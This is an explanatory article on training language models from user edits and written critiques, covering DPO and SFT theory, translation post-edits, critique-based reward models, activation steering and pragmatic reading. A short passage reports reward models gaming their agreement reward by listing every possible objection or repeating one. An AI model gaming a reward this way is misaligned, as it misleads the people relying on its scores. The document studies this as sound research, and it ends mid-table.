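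$$\frac{p_0(y)\,q(y'\mid y)}{p_0(y')\,q(y\mid y')}=\frac{p_0(y)\,p^*(y')}{p_0(y')\,p^*(y)}=\frac{e^{-c(y')/\beta}}{e^{-c(y)/\beta}}$$

The first step uses the balance equation. The second uses the formula for $p^*$, in which $p_0$ and $Z$ cancel. Turning the odds into a probability gives

$$P(y'\succ y)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(y)-c(y')}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with reward $-c/\beta$. The derivation in the paper's main text omits the factor $1/\beta$, but the proof in its appendix includes it.

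Putting numbers into an example from the same appendix shows why the factor $1/\beta$ matters. Suppose there are ten possible texts, all equally likely as drafts, and any change costs 1. Whatever the draft, the user ends up with the ideal text 28% of the time and with each of the other nine 8% of the time. The expected cost is then 0.72 for the ideal text and 0.92 for any other, and the balance equation holds if $\beta$ is about 0.16. Among edits between the ideal text and one particular alternative, $0.28/(0.28+0.08)$, or 78%, go towards the ideal. The formula also gives 78% with the factor, but only 55% without it.

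The example proves that the assumptions can all hold at once, but not that they are realistic, since its user ignores the draft and replaces even the ideal text 72% of the time.

The proof assumes that DPO's own setting, $b$, is 1, but the experiments used 0.1 or 0.5. With unlimited data and $b=0.1$, the trained model's log-probabilities would move ten times as far from $p_0$ as the ideal model's do.

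### How real edits violate it

The balance equation requires edits in both directions. Edit costs are finite, so $p^*$ gives some probability to every text the original model can write. Therefore, if our note-taker ever turns a set of paragraphs into bullets, she must sometimes turn those bullets back into the same paragraphs, which a person with a settled preference for bullets would never do.

When all the edits go in the same direction, no finite difference in reward fits them, and DPO's objective keeps improving as the reward gap between the two texts widens. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, when they trained translation models on people's corrections. They used a variant called identity preference optimisation (IPO), which aims for a fixed gap and penalises the model for overshooting it.

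The user who fixes two faults at a time also violates the equation. She turns drafts with five faults into drafts with three, and never the reverse. But both kinds of draft take her the same amount of editing, so the formula for $p^*$ gives the three-fault draft no advantage. Ranking imperfect drafts by how much editing they get would give different results for her and for a more thorough user, even though, as Misra and colleagues point out, both would be happy with the same final text.

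The derivation also fails when some edits take more effort than others. A user who finds deleting easier than adding will cut long texts more readily than she expands short ones, whichever length she prefers. It fails too if a different model wrote the drafts, because the odds then contain an extra factor that depends only on how the two models write.

Small edits are compatible with the balance equation, which restricts only the ratio between the two directions. They cause a different problem, for imitation.

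### What the theorems predict

Misra and colleagues also assume that, for any draft, the user has a probability of at least $\gamma_{\min}$ of editing it directly into the ideal text, which is the most probable text under $p^*$. They measure the gap between two models by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to the same set of texts. It runs from 0, for identical models, to 1.

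Together with the balance equation, this implies that one round of editing reduces the distance to $p^*$ to at most $1-\gamma_{\min}$ times its original value. If the original model is 0.8 from $p^*$ and $\gamma_{\min}$ is 0.25, the edited texts are at most $0.75\times0.8=0.6$ from $p^*$.

SFT trains the model to reproduce the edited texts, so the model keeps this remaining distance. The theorem for SFT has two error terms, one of which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the log grows. The other depends on $1-\gamma_{\min}$ and on how far $p_0$ was from the ideal, and more data from the same drafts does not remove it.

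The bound shrinks by the same factor each time the developer deploys the trained model, collects edits of its new drafts and trains again. In the example, it falls to about 0.25 after four rounds, ignoring sampling error. The paper's appendix has a proof that such a procedure works in the long run, though each round needs more edits than the one before.

For real documents, $\gamma_{\min}$ must be tiny, because a 100-word summary can be worded well in countless ways and the chance that a user types the most probable one is close to zero. The guaranteed improvement from SFT over the original model is then almost zero, although SFT may do much better in practice.

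The theorem for DPO has no such leftover term and does not involve $\gamma_{\min}$. With enough edits, the error can become as small as one likes. The number of edits needed depends instead on coverage, meaning how much larger the trained model's errors could be on new texts it writes than on the pairs in the log. That number also grows exponentially with how far training may move the model from $p_0$, so it could be enormous.

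The proof has a gap, however. To bring in coverage, it treats the pairs in the log as if each draft were paired with a text drawn from $p^*$. This is correct only if the user's revision does not depend on the draft, as in the ten-text example, and not if the user fixes two faults out of five. One could repair the proof by measuring coverage on the pairs that users actually produce, but the number of edits needed would then depend on the user's habits after all, because a log of half-corrected texts contains little evidence about fully corrected ones.

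Learning from cost does not need the balance equation. It works well if the cost function is simple, such as a weighted sum of a few features, and if the user already likes a reasonable share of the original model's texts. The version in the theorem is pessimistic. It considers all the cost functions that fit the log about equally well and assigns each text the highest cost that any of them predicts, which stops the model from exploiting texts whose low predicted cost is a guess. Computing this maximum is impractical for a language model, so Misra and colleagues did not test the method.

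They conclude that SFT should perform best when users' edits nearly reach the ideal or the original model was already close to it, and DPO when the log has good coverage. Learning from cost should perform best when neither condition holds but the cost function is simple.

### Training on thorough and hurried users

The experiments tested SFT and DPO on email and summary tasks adapted from PRELUDE. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the drafts. Qwen3 32B simulated a strong user, who fixes every fault, and a weak user, who fixes a random selection of them. The logs held 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails from each user, depending on the task.

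The test was always 200 rounds with the strong user, so a model trained on hurried edits still had to satisfy someone who wanted everything fixed. The score is the edit distance divided by the length of the draft, so a score above 1 means the user made more edits than there were words in the draft.

On summaries, the untrained model scored 0.95. SFT reduced this to 0.54 with the strong user's edits, but only to 0.93 with the weak user's. The theory of imitation predicts this difference, and the example of five faults would suggest it too. The result for the weak user varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.19 over three runs.

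DPO scored 0.83 after training on the weak user's edits and 1.08 after training on the strong user's, where lower is better. The strong user's thorough edits made the model worse than no training. The theory does not predict this, since pairs from the strong user should be at least as informative as pairs from the weak one.

Part of the explanation may be that the DPO-trained models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the 1,000-token limit. Changing the training settings did not fix this, so Misra and colleagues cut off each text once it began repeating a stretch of 200 characters and, for fairness, did the same to every other method's output. The scores are for these trimmed texts, and a user of the raw model would have had more to delete.

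### Combining the methods

The two methods fail in different ways, so Misra and colleagues tried two combinations. Early ensembling trains a single model on the sum of the two objectives, with a weight $\lambda$ on the SFT part. Late ensembling trains separate models by SFT, DPO and early ensembling, and decides between them during use. In round $t$ it picks the model with the lowest value of

$$\frac{C}{N}-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}}$$

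where $N$ is the number of times it has used that model and $C$ is the total editing that followed. The first part is the model's average cost. The second is a bonus for models it has seldom tried, so that one unlucky draft does not rule a model out for good.

| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
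| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Early ensemble | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Late ensemble | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

"Strong" and "weak" refer to the user in the training log. This distinction doesn't affect the untrained model, so the gap between its two email scores, 0.51 and 0.49, gives an idea of the noise.

The early ensemble did far better than either of its parts on summaries. The ranking was different on emails, where DPO beat SFT with either user's edits and scored the same for both users, as expected from the theorem. The early ensemble matched DPO when trained on the strong user's edits, but was no better than an untrained model when trained on the weak user's.

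Misra and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen $\lambda$ badly. They picked the settings that gave the highest probability to 200 held-out edits. When those edits come from a weak user, this criterion favours a model that reproduces half-corrected texts.

The late ensemble was not the best method in any column, but it never fell far behind the best. Its largest shortfall was 0.159 by the paper's measure, compared with 0.161 for the early ensemble, 0.58 for SFT and 0.87 for DPO. The difference between the two ensembles is too small to be meaningful over three runs. The late ensemble also needs time to try out its candidates, so it will perform worse than any single model that is always the best.

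Developers may train on one group of users and deploy to another. To imitate this, Misra and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 3.3 70B as the user, without any retraining. Most of the earlier results held. On summaries, the early ensemble scored 0.18 when trained on the strong user's edits and 0.26 when trained on the weak user's, against about 0.85 for the untrained model. DPO trained on the strong user's edits scored 0.97, still worse than no training.

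But DPO's lead over SFT on summaries from the weak user disappeared, with DPO scoring 0.78 and SFT 0.77. Because SFT's score varied so much in the original test, these summaries provide little evidence that comparison beats imitation when users edit only partly. The emails provide better evidence, and DPO also led there when the users were thorough. The summaries do show, with both test users, that SFT performs much worse when its training edits are incomplete.

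### Corrections by human translators

Translators have corrected machine output for years, so there are large logs of real edits that include both the draft and the revision. Berger and colleagues trained a translation model on 7,000 corrected sentences translated from English to German and 9,290 from English to Russian.

They found that SFT on the corrections also raised the probability of the faulty drafts, although the model never saw them in training. A draft and its correction share most of their words, so raising the probability of one tends to raise that of the other. IPO lowered the probability of both the drafts and the corrections. Before training, the model gave the German correction a higher probability than the draft in 58% of test pairs. This rose to 62% with SFT, 68% with IPO, and 70% with SFT followed by IPO.

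For Russian, IPO alone failed. The original model often translated its instructions instead of the source sentence, and it scored 65 on an automatic quality measure, where the human corrections scored 94. IPO raised the model's score to 73, and SFT raised it to 94. Training on comparisons changes the relative probability of two texts, but if both start out very improbable, the model may still write neither. In both languages, SFT followed by a form of preference training gave the best results. Combining the two methods may also explain why the early ensemble did so well on summaries, since its SFT part keeps the revision probable while its DPO part moves the model away from the draft.

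Edits are harder to learn from when the model has improved since people made them. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a much stronger model on corrections of an older system at Amazon. The corrections stayed close to the old drafts, with 55% nearer to the old system's output and 24% nearer to the new model's. So they were often worse overall than what the new model already wrote, but they still contained useful evidence on particular points, such as the company's preference for conversational Hindi over formal vocabulary.

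Here the revision is better than its draft, but it is the wrong thing for a model to imitate. Dhaipule and colleagues used a language model to judge translations on seven quality checks. SFT raised the share that passed all seven by 1.8 percentage points, and DPO lowered it by 0.4 points, which is within the noise.

Their own method raised it by 14.9 points. The method tends to lower the probability of both texts, the draft's more than the revision's. It also penalises the model if its own earlier translation becomes less probable, and limits how far the model's predictions can shift at each word. Removing the word-by-word limit reduced the gain to 7.4 points, and removing the penalty as well reduced it to 0.6. Professional translators who checked 2,000 segments found a gain of 13.8 points. The pass rate for accuracy fell by 5.4 points in the model's evaluation and 3.5 in the translators',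 mostly because of minor untranslated passages. The method is also unsuitable when the revisions are better than the model's own output in every respect, because it discourages the model from copying them.

The same study casts doubt on similarity to human edits as a measure of success. SFT had the highest word overlap with the translators' corrections, 8.4 points above the untrained model, but it barely improved scores on the quality checks. The new method improved those scores the most and had the lowest overlap of all. A developer who chose the method that best predicted held-out edits would therefore have picked SFT over the better method.

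These translation logs don't show what would happen if each edit fixed a single fault. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) describes an experiment close to this, in which people marked and criticised passages in a model's answers. A model then revised each answer one criticised passage at a time, and each step produced a pair of texts for preference training. Training on these pairs worked better than training on ordinary choices between two answers. Some of the advantage may come from having more data, since the steps produced 1,303 pairs and the ordinary choices only 277. The quality of the revisions also depended on how well the model understood each criticism.

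## How is a free-text critique turned into a training signal?

Suppose our note-taker asks an assistant whether coffee counts towards her daily water intake. The assistant correctly replies that it does, then adds two paragraphs on why she should cut down on caffeine. She writes back, "accurate, but it lectures me".

When a user edits a reply, for example by deleting two paragraphs, a developer can train the assistant on the edited version. A free-text critique doesn't include a corrected reply, but the developer can have a model rewrite the original to address the objection, use the critique to train a reward model on what people object to, or save it in some form for use only in future answers to that user.

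### Training on a revised answer

In the simplest method, a language model receives the question, the reply and the remark, and writes a new reply. Here it might cut the advice and keep the sentence about coffee. SFT then trains the assistant to produce the new reply when given only the question, without the remark.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators described only the most important flaw in each of 5,000 summaries, and a GPT-3 model revised the summaries. Fine-tuning on the revisions worked at least as well as fine-tuning on human-written summaries. When a reward model trained on comparisons also picked the best of 64 outputs from the fine-tuned model, human judges preferred the result to human-written summaries 50.8% of the time.

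Jin, Mehri and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language*, tested whether training on critiques helps. People wrote a critique and a revision for each of 1,000 draft answers. A model trained on the drafts and revisions had a win rate of 58.5% against one trained on the revisions alone. A model trained on the critiques as well had a win rate of 54.0% against the one trained on drafts and revisions, so the critiques helped, but less than the drafts did. Annotators had to avoid phrases such as "in my opinion", a rule that would probably have excluded "it lectures me".

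Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback for Personalized Question Answering*, adapted the method to individual users, with a model writing the critiques. Their benchmark, LaMP-QA, contains real users' questions, a profile of each user's earlier questions, and an account in which the user explains what she wants to know. Each account comes with a list of points that a good answer should cover. A round of training goes as follows:

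1. The assistant answers the question with the help of ten items from the user's profile.
2. A feedback model reads the answer, the profile items and the user's account, and writes a critique.
3. The assistant revises its answer, and SFT trains it to write the revised answer directly.

If our note-taker's account showed that she already knew about caffeine, the feedback model might write, "Accurate, but leave out the health advice". To train the feedback model, Salemi and Zamani sampled 16 critiques of each answer and kept the one whose revision scored best against the list of points. After training, the assistant answers new questions from the profile alone.

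The method with critiques averaged 0.469 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.416 for an assistant that ignored the profile and 0.453 for the best earlier method, which plans each answer before writing it. A fourth method, which used the list of points as a numerical reward, sampled 16 answers to each question, trained on the highest-scoring one, and averaged 0.442. But on questions about arts and entertainment, the method with critiques scored slightly lower than both the numerical-reward method and the planning method.

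Human judges compared 100 answers from the method with critiques against those from the planning method. They preferred the method with critiques in 44% of cases and the planning method in 23%, with the rest tied. They judged the answers by the same lists of points, so their verdicts support the automatic scores but do not show which answers the users would have preferred.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from putting the feedback into words. The feedback model had access to the user's account and could pass details from it to the assistant, whereas the method with a numerical reward used the account only to score answers written without it. The feedback model also had an easier task than a system that processes real critiques, because it did not have to interpret a person's short remarks.

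### Pairing the revision with the original

The original reply and its revision also form a pair for DPO, here with the short answer preferred to the one with the lecture.

A model wrote the revision, and some of its changes may have nothing to do with the user's complaint. If the revision also drops a useful figure on safe amounts of coffee, DPO treats that omission as an improvement too.

Salemi and Zamani tried DPO on their revised answers and found that SFT did as well or significantly better, except in the first round on arts questions. They suggest that the assistant's first drafts soon become almost as good as the revisions, and that DPO then widens the gap between the probabilities of two texts that hardly differ. Misra and colleagues had found DPO better than SFT when training on edited emails, so the better method seems to depend on how good the revisions are and how much they differ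 from the drafts.

### Training a reward model on written assessments

Both methods described so far use a critique only to improve the answer it was about, but a reward model trained on critiques can score answers nobody has critiqued.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies how to train a model when expert judgements are scarce. In one experiment, a small model wrote short stories, and a much stronger model, standing in for a human expert, wrote a detailed assessment of each story that ended with a score. Ye and Benton trained a small reward model to reproduce these assessments and used it to train the story writer. They regularly updated the reward model with assessments of new stories.

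For the coffee reply, such a reward model would learn to write that the answer is accurate but preachy before giving a score. A reward model trained only on the scores would have to infer why this reply scored lower than another accurate one.

The method achieved about 80% of the improvement from training directly on the expert model's scores, with up to 20 times fewer expert judgements. When the reward model was trained only on scores, the story writer's stories started getting worse earlier in training, as judged by the expert model. So the written assessments made the reward model harder to exploit, although this expert always explained its scores at length and human critics often don't.

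### Rewarding the reasons behind a choice

Wang and colleagues studied reward models that write a critique of two answers and then choose one. As the first section described, about 20 to 30% of the models' correct choices came with flawed critiques. With only two answers to choose from, a reward model that guesses is right half the time, and ordinary training rewards every correct guess. In mathematics, where there are many possible wrong answers, the models Wang and colleagues tested rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning.

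Their method, Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback (RM-NLHF), also rewards agreement with a critique that a person wrote. Suppose answer A to the coffee question includes the lecture and answer B does not. An annotator prefers B and writes, "both are accurate, but A lectures me". The reward model writes several critiques of this pair, and a separate language model compares the main points of each with the annotator's. It measures their agreement by

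$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of the reward model's points that the annotator also made, and recall is the share of the annotator's points that the reward model also made. The reward depends on both the choice and the agreement:

- A wrong choice earns 0, whatever the critique.
- A correct choice earns 1.
- A correct choice with an $F_1$ above 0.5 earns $1+\lambda$, where the developer sets $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

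If the reward model chooses B because both answers are accurate, A is preachy and B is easier to read, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and $F_1$ is 0.8, so the reward is $1+\lambda$. If it chooses B only because B is shorter, the reward is 1. Training makes critiques more likely when their reward is above the average for the same pair. If the reward depended only on the choice, critiques that all chose B would get the same reward, and the model would learn nothing from them.

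Wang and colleagues also had a language model judge critiques without a human critique for comparison. They labelled 49 critiques by hand as sound or flawed. GPT-5-mini's judgements matched 24 of these labels when it judged the critiques directly, and 42 when it compared their main points with a human critique. The sample is small, but it suggests that this model, at least, needed the human critique as a reference.

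A reward model can exploit the agreement measure. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only recall, the reward model listed as many objections as it could. With $F_1$ as the reward, it eventually began repeating the same objection, so they instructed the comparing model to check for repetition first.

### MetaRM, for pairs without critiques

Wang and colleagues used 164,062 pairs, of which only 36,255 had human critiques, all from the HelpSteer3 dataset. When they gave the bonus for agreement only on pairs with a human critique, the reward model did worse than with no bonus at all. They attribute this to the inconsistent rewards.

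They therefore trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict the reward for a critique without seeing a human one. It learns from the pairs that have human critiques. On the other pairs, a correct choice earns

$$1+\max(0,\hat R-1)$$

where $\hat R$ is MetaRM's prediction. A prediction of 1.3 gives a reward of 1.3, while a prediction of 0.8 gives a reward of 1. A wrong choice still earns nothing.

As the reward model's critiques change during training, a MetaRM trained only at the start becomes less accurate. Wang and colleagues therefore update it at every step on new critiques of the HelpSteer3 pairs. When they withheld half of that dataset's human critiques, this method performed about as well as training with all of them.

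On average, RM-NLHF chose correctly more often than reward models trained from the same base models to make correct choices. Across seven benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0%, compared with 70.4% for the best of the other models. The paper reports an average of 64.8% for the 7-billion-parameter version, but the seven scores in its results average 63.4%. The best other model of that size averaged 59.0%.

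The competing models were trained on different data, so a better comparison is the same small model trained on the same data without the reward for agreement, which averaged 61.6%. By that comparison, the critiques added about 1.9 percentage points, or 3.2 using the published average.

### EnGRICH and its list of points

MetaRM turns each critique into a single number, which does not show what the critique got wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, replace it with a system called MetaCritic, which has two parts. One writes a list of points that a good critique of a given pair should make. The other checks the reward model's critique against each point and labels it as matched, missing or incorrect. If $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of points with these labels, the critique's score is

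$$q=\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

For the coffee question, the list might have three points: both answers are accurate, A gives unwanted advice, and B answers directly. A critique that makes the first and third points but omits the second scores $4/(4+1)=0.8$. If it instead calls the advice helpful, it scores $4/(4+2)=0.67$. All points count equally, so a critique can score 0.8 while missing the user's only complaint.

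As in RM-NLHF, the score adds to the reward only when the choice is correct. If all the critiques of a pair lead to the wrong choice, EnGRICH shows the reward model the list and the labels for one of those critiques and has it try again without giving it the right answer. A new critique that leads to the correct choice replaces the old one.

Li and colleagues used 12,000 response pairs with human critiques from HelpSteer3 and 48,000 with only a choice. A large language model turned the human critiques into lists of points, and MetaCritic learned from these to write its own lists. Further training on the pairs with critiques rewarded MetaCritic for lists that ranked the reward model's critiques in the same order as the human-based list. On the other pairs, it rewarded MetaCritic for lists that gave higher scores to critiques ending in the correct choice.

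Every method in the table was trained on the same two base models. The figures are average accuracy over seven benchmarks, six of which Wang and colleagues had also used.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| SFT on human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for correct choices only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.2 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

EnGRICH gained about 3 points over training on choices alone. RM-NLHF gained almost nothing on one model and did slightly worse on the other. Li and colleagues used less data and different base models, and they may not have tuned RM-NLHF as carefully as their own method. Even so, their results cast doubt on how widely RM-NLHF's gains apply.

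Other tests by Li and colleagues show how much EnGRICH depends on preference labels. In one version, the part that writes the lists was trained only on human critiques, and Gemma averaged 66.7, below the 67.4 it reached with choices alone. In another, they used the lists only on the pairs with human critiques, and Gemma averaged 67.4, the same as with choices alone. Accuracy improved only when EnGRICH also used its lists on the other 48,000 pairs and kept adjusting them to fit people's choices.

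The critiques themselves improved. With the full method, 17.1% of Gemma's correct choices had flawed critiques, compared with 25.8% when the score from the list did not count towards the reward. A language model identified the flaws by comparing Gemma's critiques with human ones.

### The same words for different wants

A reward model can match a critique without identifying what the critic wanted. When our note-taker wrote "it lectures me", she may have wanted no unsolicited health advice, or she may have been happy to get the advice but disliked the superior tone. A reward model that writes "A lectures the user" matches her critique in both cases.

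Suppose two users ask whether they can take two medicines together, and one dislikes unrequested advice while the other dislikes the assistant's tone. The assistant might leave out a warning about alcohol for the first user, but it should give the second the warning in one plain sentence. Neither RM-NLHF nor EnGRICH tests whether a reward model can tell these two users apart.

The agreement check can also be too strict. Suppose the reward model prefers B because A "assumes she drinks too much coffee". That may be what annoyed her, but the comparing model could treat it as a different point from lecturing and withhold the bonus.

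A better test would ask the person who wrote a critique to judge new answers that separate its possible meanings, such as a polite reply with advice and a condescending reply without advice. The benchmarks for RM-NLHF and EnGRICH measure agreement with labels, many of which come from majority votes, so they show whether critiques help a reward model learn common standards of quality. Wang and colleagues warn that the critiques in HelpSteer3 may not transfer well to groups of people with different preferences.

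### Keeping the critique for one user

For a single user, an assistant could save a critique such as "don't lecture me" and include it in every later prompt, but it may then apply the instruction where the user didn't intend it. It could also infer a description of the user's preferences from the critique, as CIPHER does from edits.

Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, use neither text nor fine-tuning. They work with activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes and writes text. In each past conversation, they record the average activations over the assistant's first reply, $h_{s,0}$, and over a reply it wrote after the user's feedback, $h_{s,1}$. The user's direction is the average change over $S$ conversations:

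$$v=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}(h_{s,1}-h_{s,0})$$

When she asks a new question, UPSHIFT adds $\alpha v$ to the activations at one layer of the model, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The change in activations after the critique "accurate, but it lectures me" might reflect both a plainer tone and the removal of the material about caffeine. If she objects to lecturing in many conversations on different topics, the changes in tone should add up, while those specific to caffeine should mostly average out.

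Language models rather than people gave the feedback in this experiment. They simulated 40 users based on public LinkedIn profiles, and each user had 60 conversations with an assistant. Another language model, which could also see the profile, then compared replies on ten new topics per user. The researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by their wins and losses. With the best settings, the rating rose from 1364 to 1605 for an assistant based on a small model and from 1342 to 1592 for one based on a larger model. By the usual Elo formula, either increase corresponds to winning about 80% of direct comparisons with the unmodified assistant.

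To test whether the directions were personal, the researchers replaced five users' directions with those of other users. A user's own direction rated 32 to 72 points higher than the others' on the small model, depending on the settings, and 37 to 105 points higher on the larger one. The researchers conclude that the gains come from each user's own direction. But these differences are less than half of the total gains of about 240 and 250 points, so if the two tests are comparable, another user's direction would have provided most of the benefit. Perhaps replies written after feedback have something in common whoever the user is, such as being more specific.

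The LinkedIn profiles described people's careers but not the kind of answers they liked. The models playing the users had to make up these preferences, so there was no true preference to compare with the direction that UPSHIFT found. The researchers also acknowledge that a single direction cannot represent preferences that depend on the task. For example, it could not make an assistant drop the advice when our note-taker asks about coffee but keep the warnings when she asks about medicines.

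## How much does a pragmatic reading recover, and when does it read too much in?

Our note-taker wrote "It lectures me" about the coffee answer, but she could have written "leave out the health advice" or "don't talk down to me" instead. To read her remark pragmatically, an assistant needs a model of how she chooses among such remarks, so the reading can only be as good as that model.

### The rational speech act model

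The psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed the best-known model of this kind, the rational speech act model, in 2012. Write $u$ for a remark and $w$ for what the speaker wants. With a cost for each remark, as in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* by Naszádi, Oliehoek and Monz (2024), the model has three lines:

$$L_0(w\mid u)\propto T(u,w)\,P(w)$$

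$$S_1(u\mid w)\propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\ln L_0(w\mid u)-C(u)]\big)$$

$$L_1(w\mid u)\propto S_1(u\mid w)\,P(w)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", and the probabilities on each left-hand side add up to 1. $P(w)$ is how likely each want is before the speaker says anything.

- The literal listener, $L_0$, rules out every want that the remark does not fit. $T(u,w)$ is 1 if the remark is true of that want and 0 if not.
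- The speaker, $S_1$, prefers remarks that would lead a literal listener to the right want, minus the cost $C(u)$ of making them. A larger $\alpha$ makes her pick the best remark more consistently.
- The pragmatic listener, $L_1$, works backwards from the speaker's remark to the wants that would have made her choose it.

Suppose our note-taker is equally likely to want her summary just shorter, or shorter and in bullets. She can write "too long" or "too long, and use bullets". She writes "too long", which is true in both cases, so the literal listener gives each a probability of 50%.

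The pragmatic listener considers what the user would have written if she had wanted bullets. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the model doesn't penalize any remark, she would have written "too long" only a third of the time, because the longer remark is twice as useful to her. If she had only wanted the summary shorter, she would always have written "too long". The probability that she doesn't want bullets is therefore $1/(1+1/3)$, or 75%.

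A listener can conclude less from the absence of a remark if it would have taken more effort to write. Suppose our note-taker is typing on her phone, so the longer remark carries an effort penalty of 2. A user who wants bullets would then write just "too long" 79% of the time, and the probability that our note-taker doesn't want them falls to 56%.

### Easy deletions and laborious additions

Edits have costs too. Deleting a paragraph takes a moment. With made-up numbers, say that a user who wants brevity does it 60% of the time, and that a user who is indifferent to length does it 30% of the time, perhaps because the paragraph was dull. Adding a paragraph is laborious. A user who wants more detail does it only 20% of the time, and an indifferent user 2% of the time. If each preference is as likely as indifference to begin with, then

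$$P(\text{wants brevity}\mid\text{deletes})=\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.3}\approx0.67$$

$$P(\text{wants detail}\mid\text{adds})=\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.02}\approx0.91$$

Additions are rarer than deletions, even among users who want them, but they are much stronger evidence of the preference. A user with the preference is twice as likely as an indifferent user to make a deletion, and ten times as likely to make an addition. If a user's edits to different documents are independent, it takes four deletions to outweigh one addition, because three give a likelihood ratio of only 8 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 for the addition.

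A literal reading misses this difference because it treats the revised text as the ideal in both cases. Edit distance also misses it when the two paragraphs have the same length. Unequal effort violates Misra and colleagues' balance equation, but a pragmatic reading can use the unequal effort as evidence.

These conclusions depend on the assumed probabilities. Suppose this user often pastes in paragraphs from her own notes, so that she adds one 15% of the time even when she doesn't care about detail. The probability that she cares about detail after an addition is now $0.2/0.35$, or 57%, but an assistant using the original numbers would still put it at 91%.

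The assistant can also leave the true explanation off its list. Our note-taker may have had only three lines left in her notebook, in which case she would have deleted a paragraph 90% of the time. If the assistant includes this explanation and gives all three explanations equal prior probability, the probability that she generally wants brevity is $0.6/(0.6+0.3+0.9)$, or 33%. If it leaves the notebook explanation out, it gets 67%.

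### Teaching a robot by chat

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) tested literal and pragmatic readings on remarks that people wrote freely. In the study, 208 people played a ten-level game in pairs, one as teacher and one as learner. The learner had eight seconds per level to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see these values, and after each level the teacher sent the learner chat messages.

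Teachers praised or criticised what the learner had just done in 63% of the levels, described the objects in 34%, and said where the learner should have gone in 6%. They mostly started with descriptions and moved on to praise as the learner improved.

The researchers then replaced the human learner with a program. Their literal program handles a message in three steps:

1. A classifier decides whether the message is an evaluation, a description or an instruction, and a standard sentiment tool scores how positive it is.
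2. The program assigns the score to particular features. "Keep it up excellent" applies to whatever the learner just collected, "Top left would have been better" to the objects in that corner, and a remark about light-blue squares to light-blue squares.
3. The program treats the score as a noisy measurement of what those features are worth and updates its estimates.

The pragmatic program adds two rules. It counts a teacher's mention of something without any sentiment, as in "pink circles", as praise. It also counts every message against the features the teacher did not mention, on the assumption that people mention what matters.

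A third program was a small neural network that learned to predict the values directly from 388 recorded levels. The table gives each learner's average score as a percentage of the best possible. The researchers tested the programs both on messages from the original game and with 148 new participants, whose messages could respond to what the program did.

| Learner | Recorded messages | Live teachers |
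|---|---|---|
| Literal program | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Pragmatic program | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Human learner | not applicable | 44.3 |

The pragmatic program beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9) and nearly matched the human learners. The humans had an advantage over the programs because they saw their scores after each level, but some of them ignored their teachers.

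This program follows two fixed rules rather than modeling how a speaker chooses among possible remarks. The first rule partly makes up for a weakness in the literal program, whose sentiment tool rates "pink circles" as neutral even though almost anyone would understand those words as a recommendation. Since the scores are for both rules together, they don't show how much the rule about unmentioned features contributed.

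That second rule could easily do harm outside the game. If a user says "I like the bullets", the rule would count against the plain wording and the short introduction, even though she may have liked those too.

### Advice for mushroom pickers

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, used a listener that does model the speaker. In their experiment, participants played guides who advised tourists on picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value was the sum of its colour value (green 2, red 0, blue −2) and its texture value (spotted 1, solid 0, striped −1). Each tourist picked one mushroom from each patch of three.

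The guide could see only the first patch, and the tourist visited only that patch or went on to one or three others. The guide chose one piece of advice from a menu of instructions, which named a mushroom (such as "take the spotted red one"), and descriptions, which gave the value of one feature (such as "spotted is +1").

The researchers call the number of patches that the speaker has in mind her horizon, $H$. Their speaker model values a remark by the reward it should bring the listener:

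$$U=\frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{present}}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{H}\Big)U_{\text{future}}$$

For a tourist who visits only one patch, only the mushrooms in view matter, and an instruction usually works best. As $H$ grows and the tourist visits more patches, the guide should care more about patches she can't see, where a description is more useful. Participants preferred instructions for tourists with one patch and descriptions for the others.

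The researchers collected 2,772 remarks from 99 people and gave them to listeners that interpreted them in different ways. The second column of the table shows the average value of the mushrooms each listener would pick in later patches. Picking at random would average 0, and knowing all the values would give 1.75. The last column shows the total value each listener lost over 25 picks compared with always choosing the best mushroom. In this test, the listener also learned from the mushrooms it picked.

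| How the listener interprets the advice | Average value | Value lost over 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no advice | not given | 12.14 |
| Literally | 0.79 | 10.23 |
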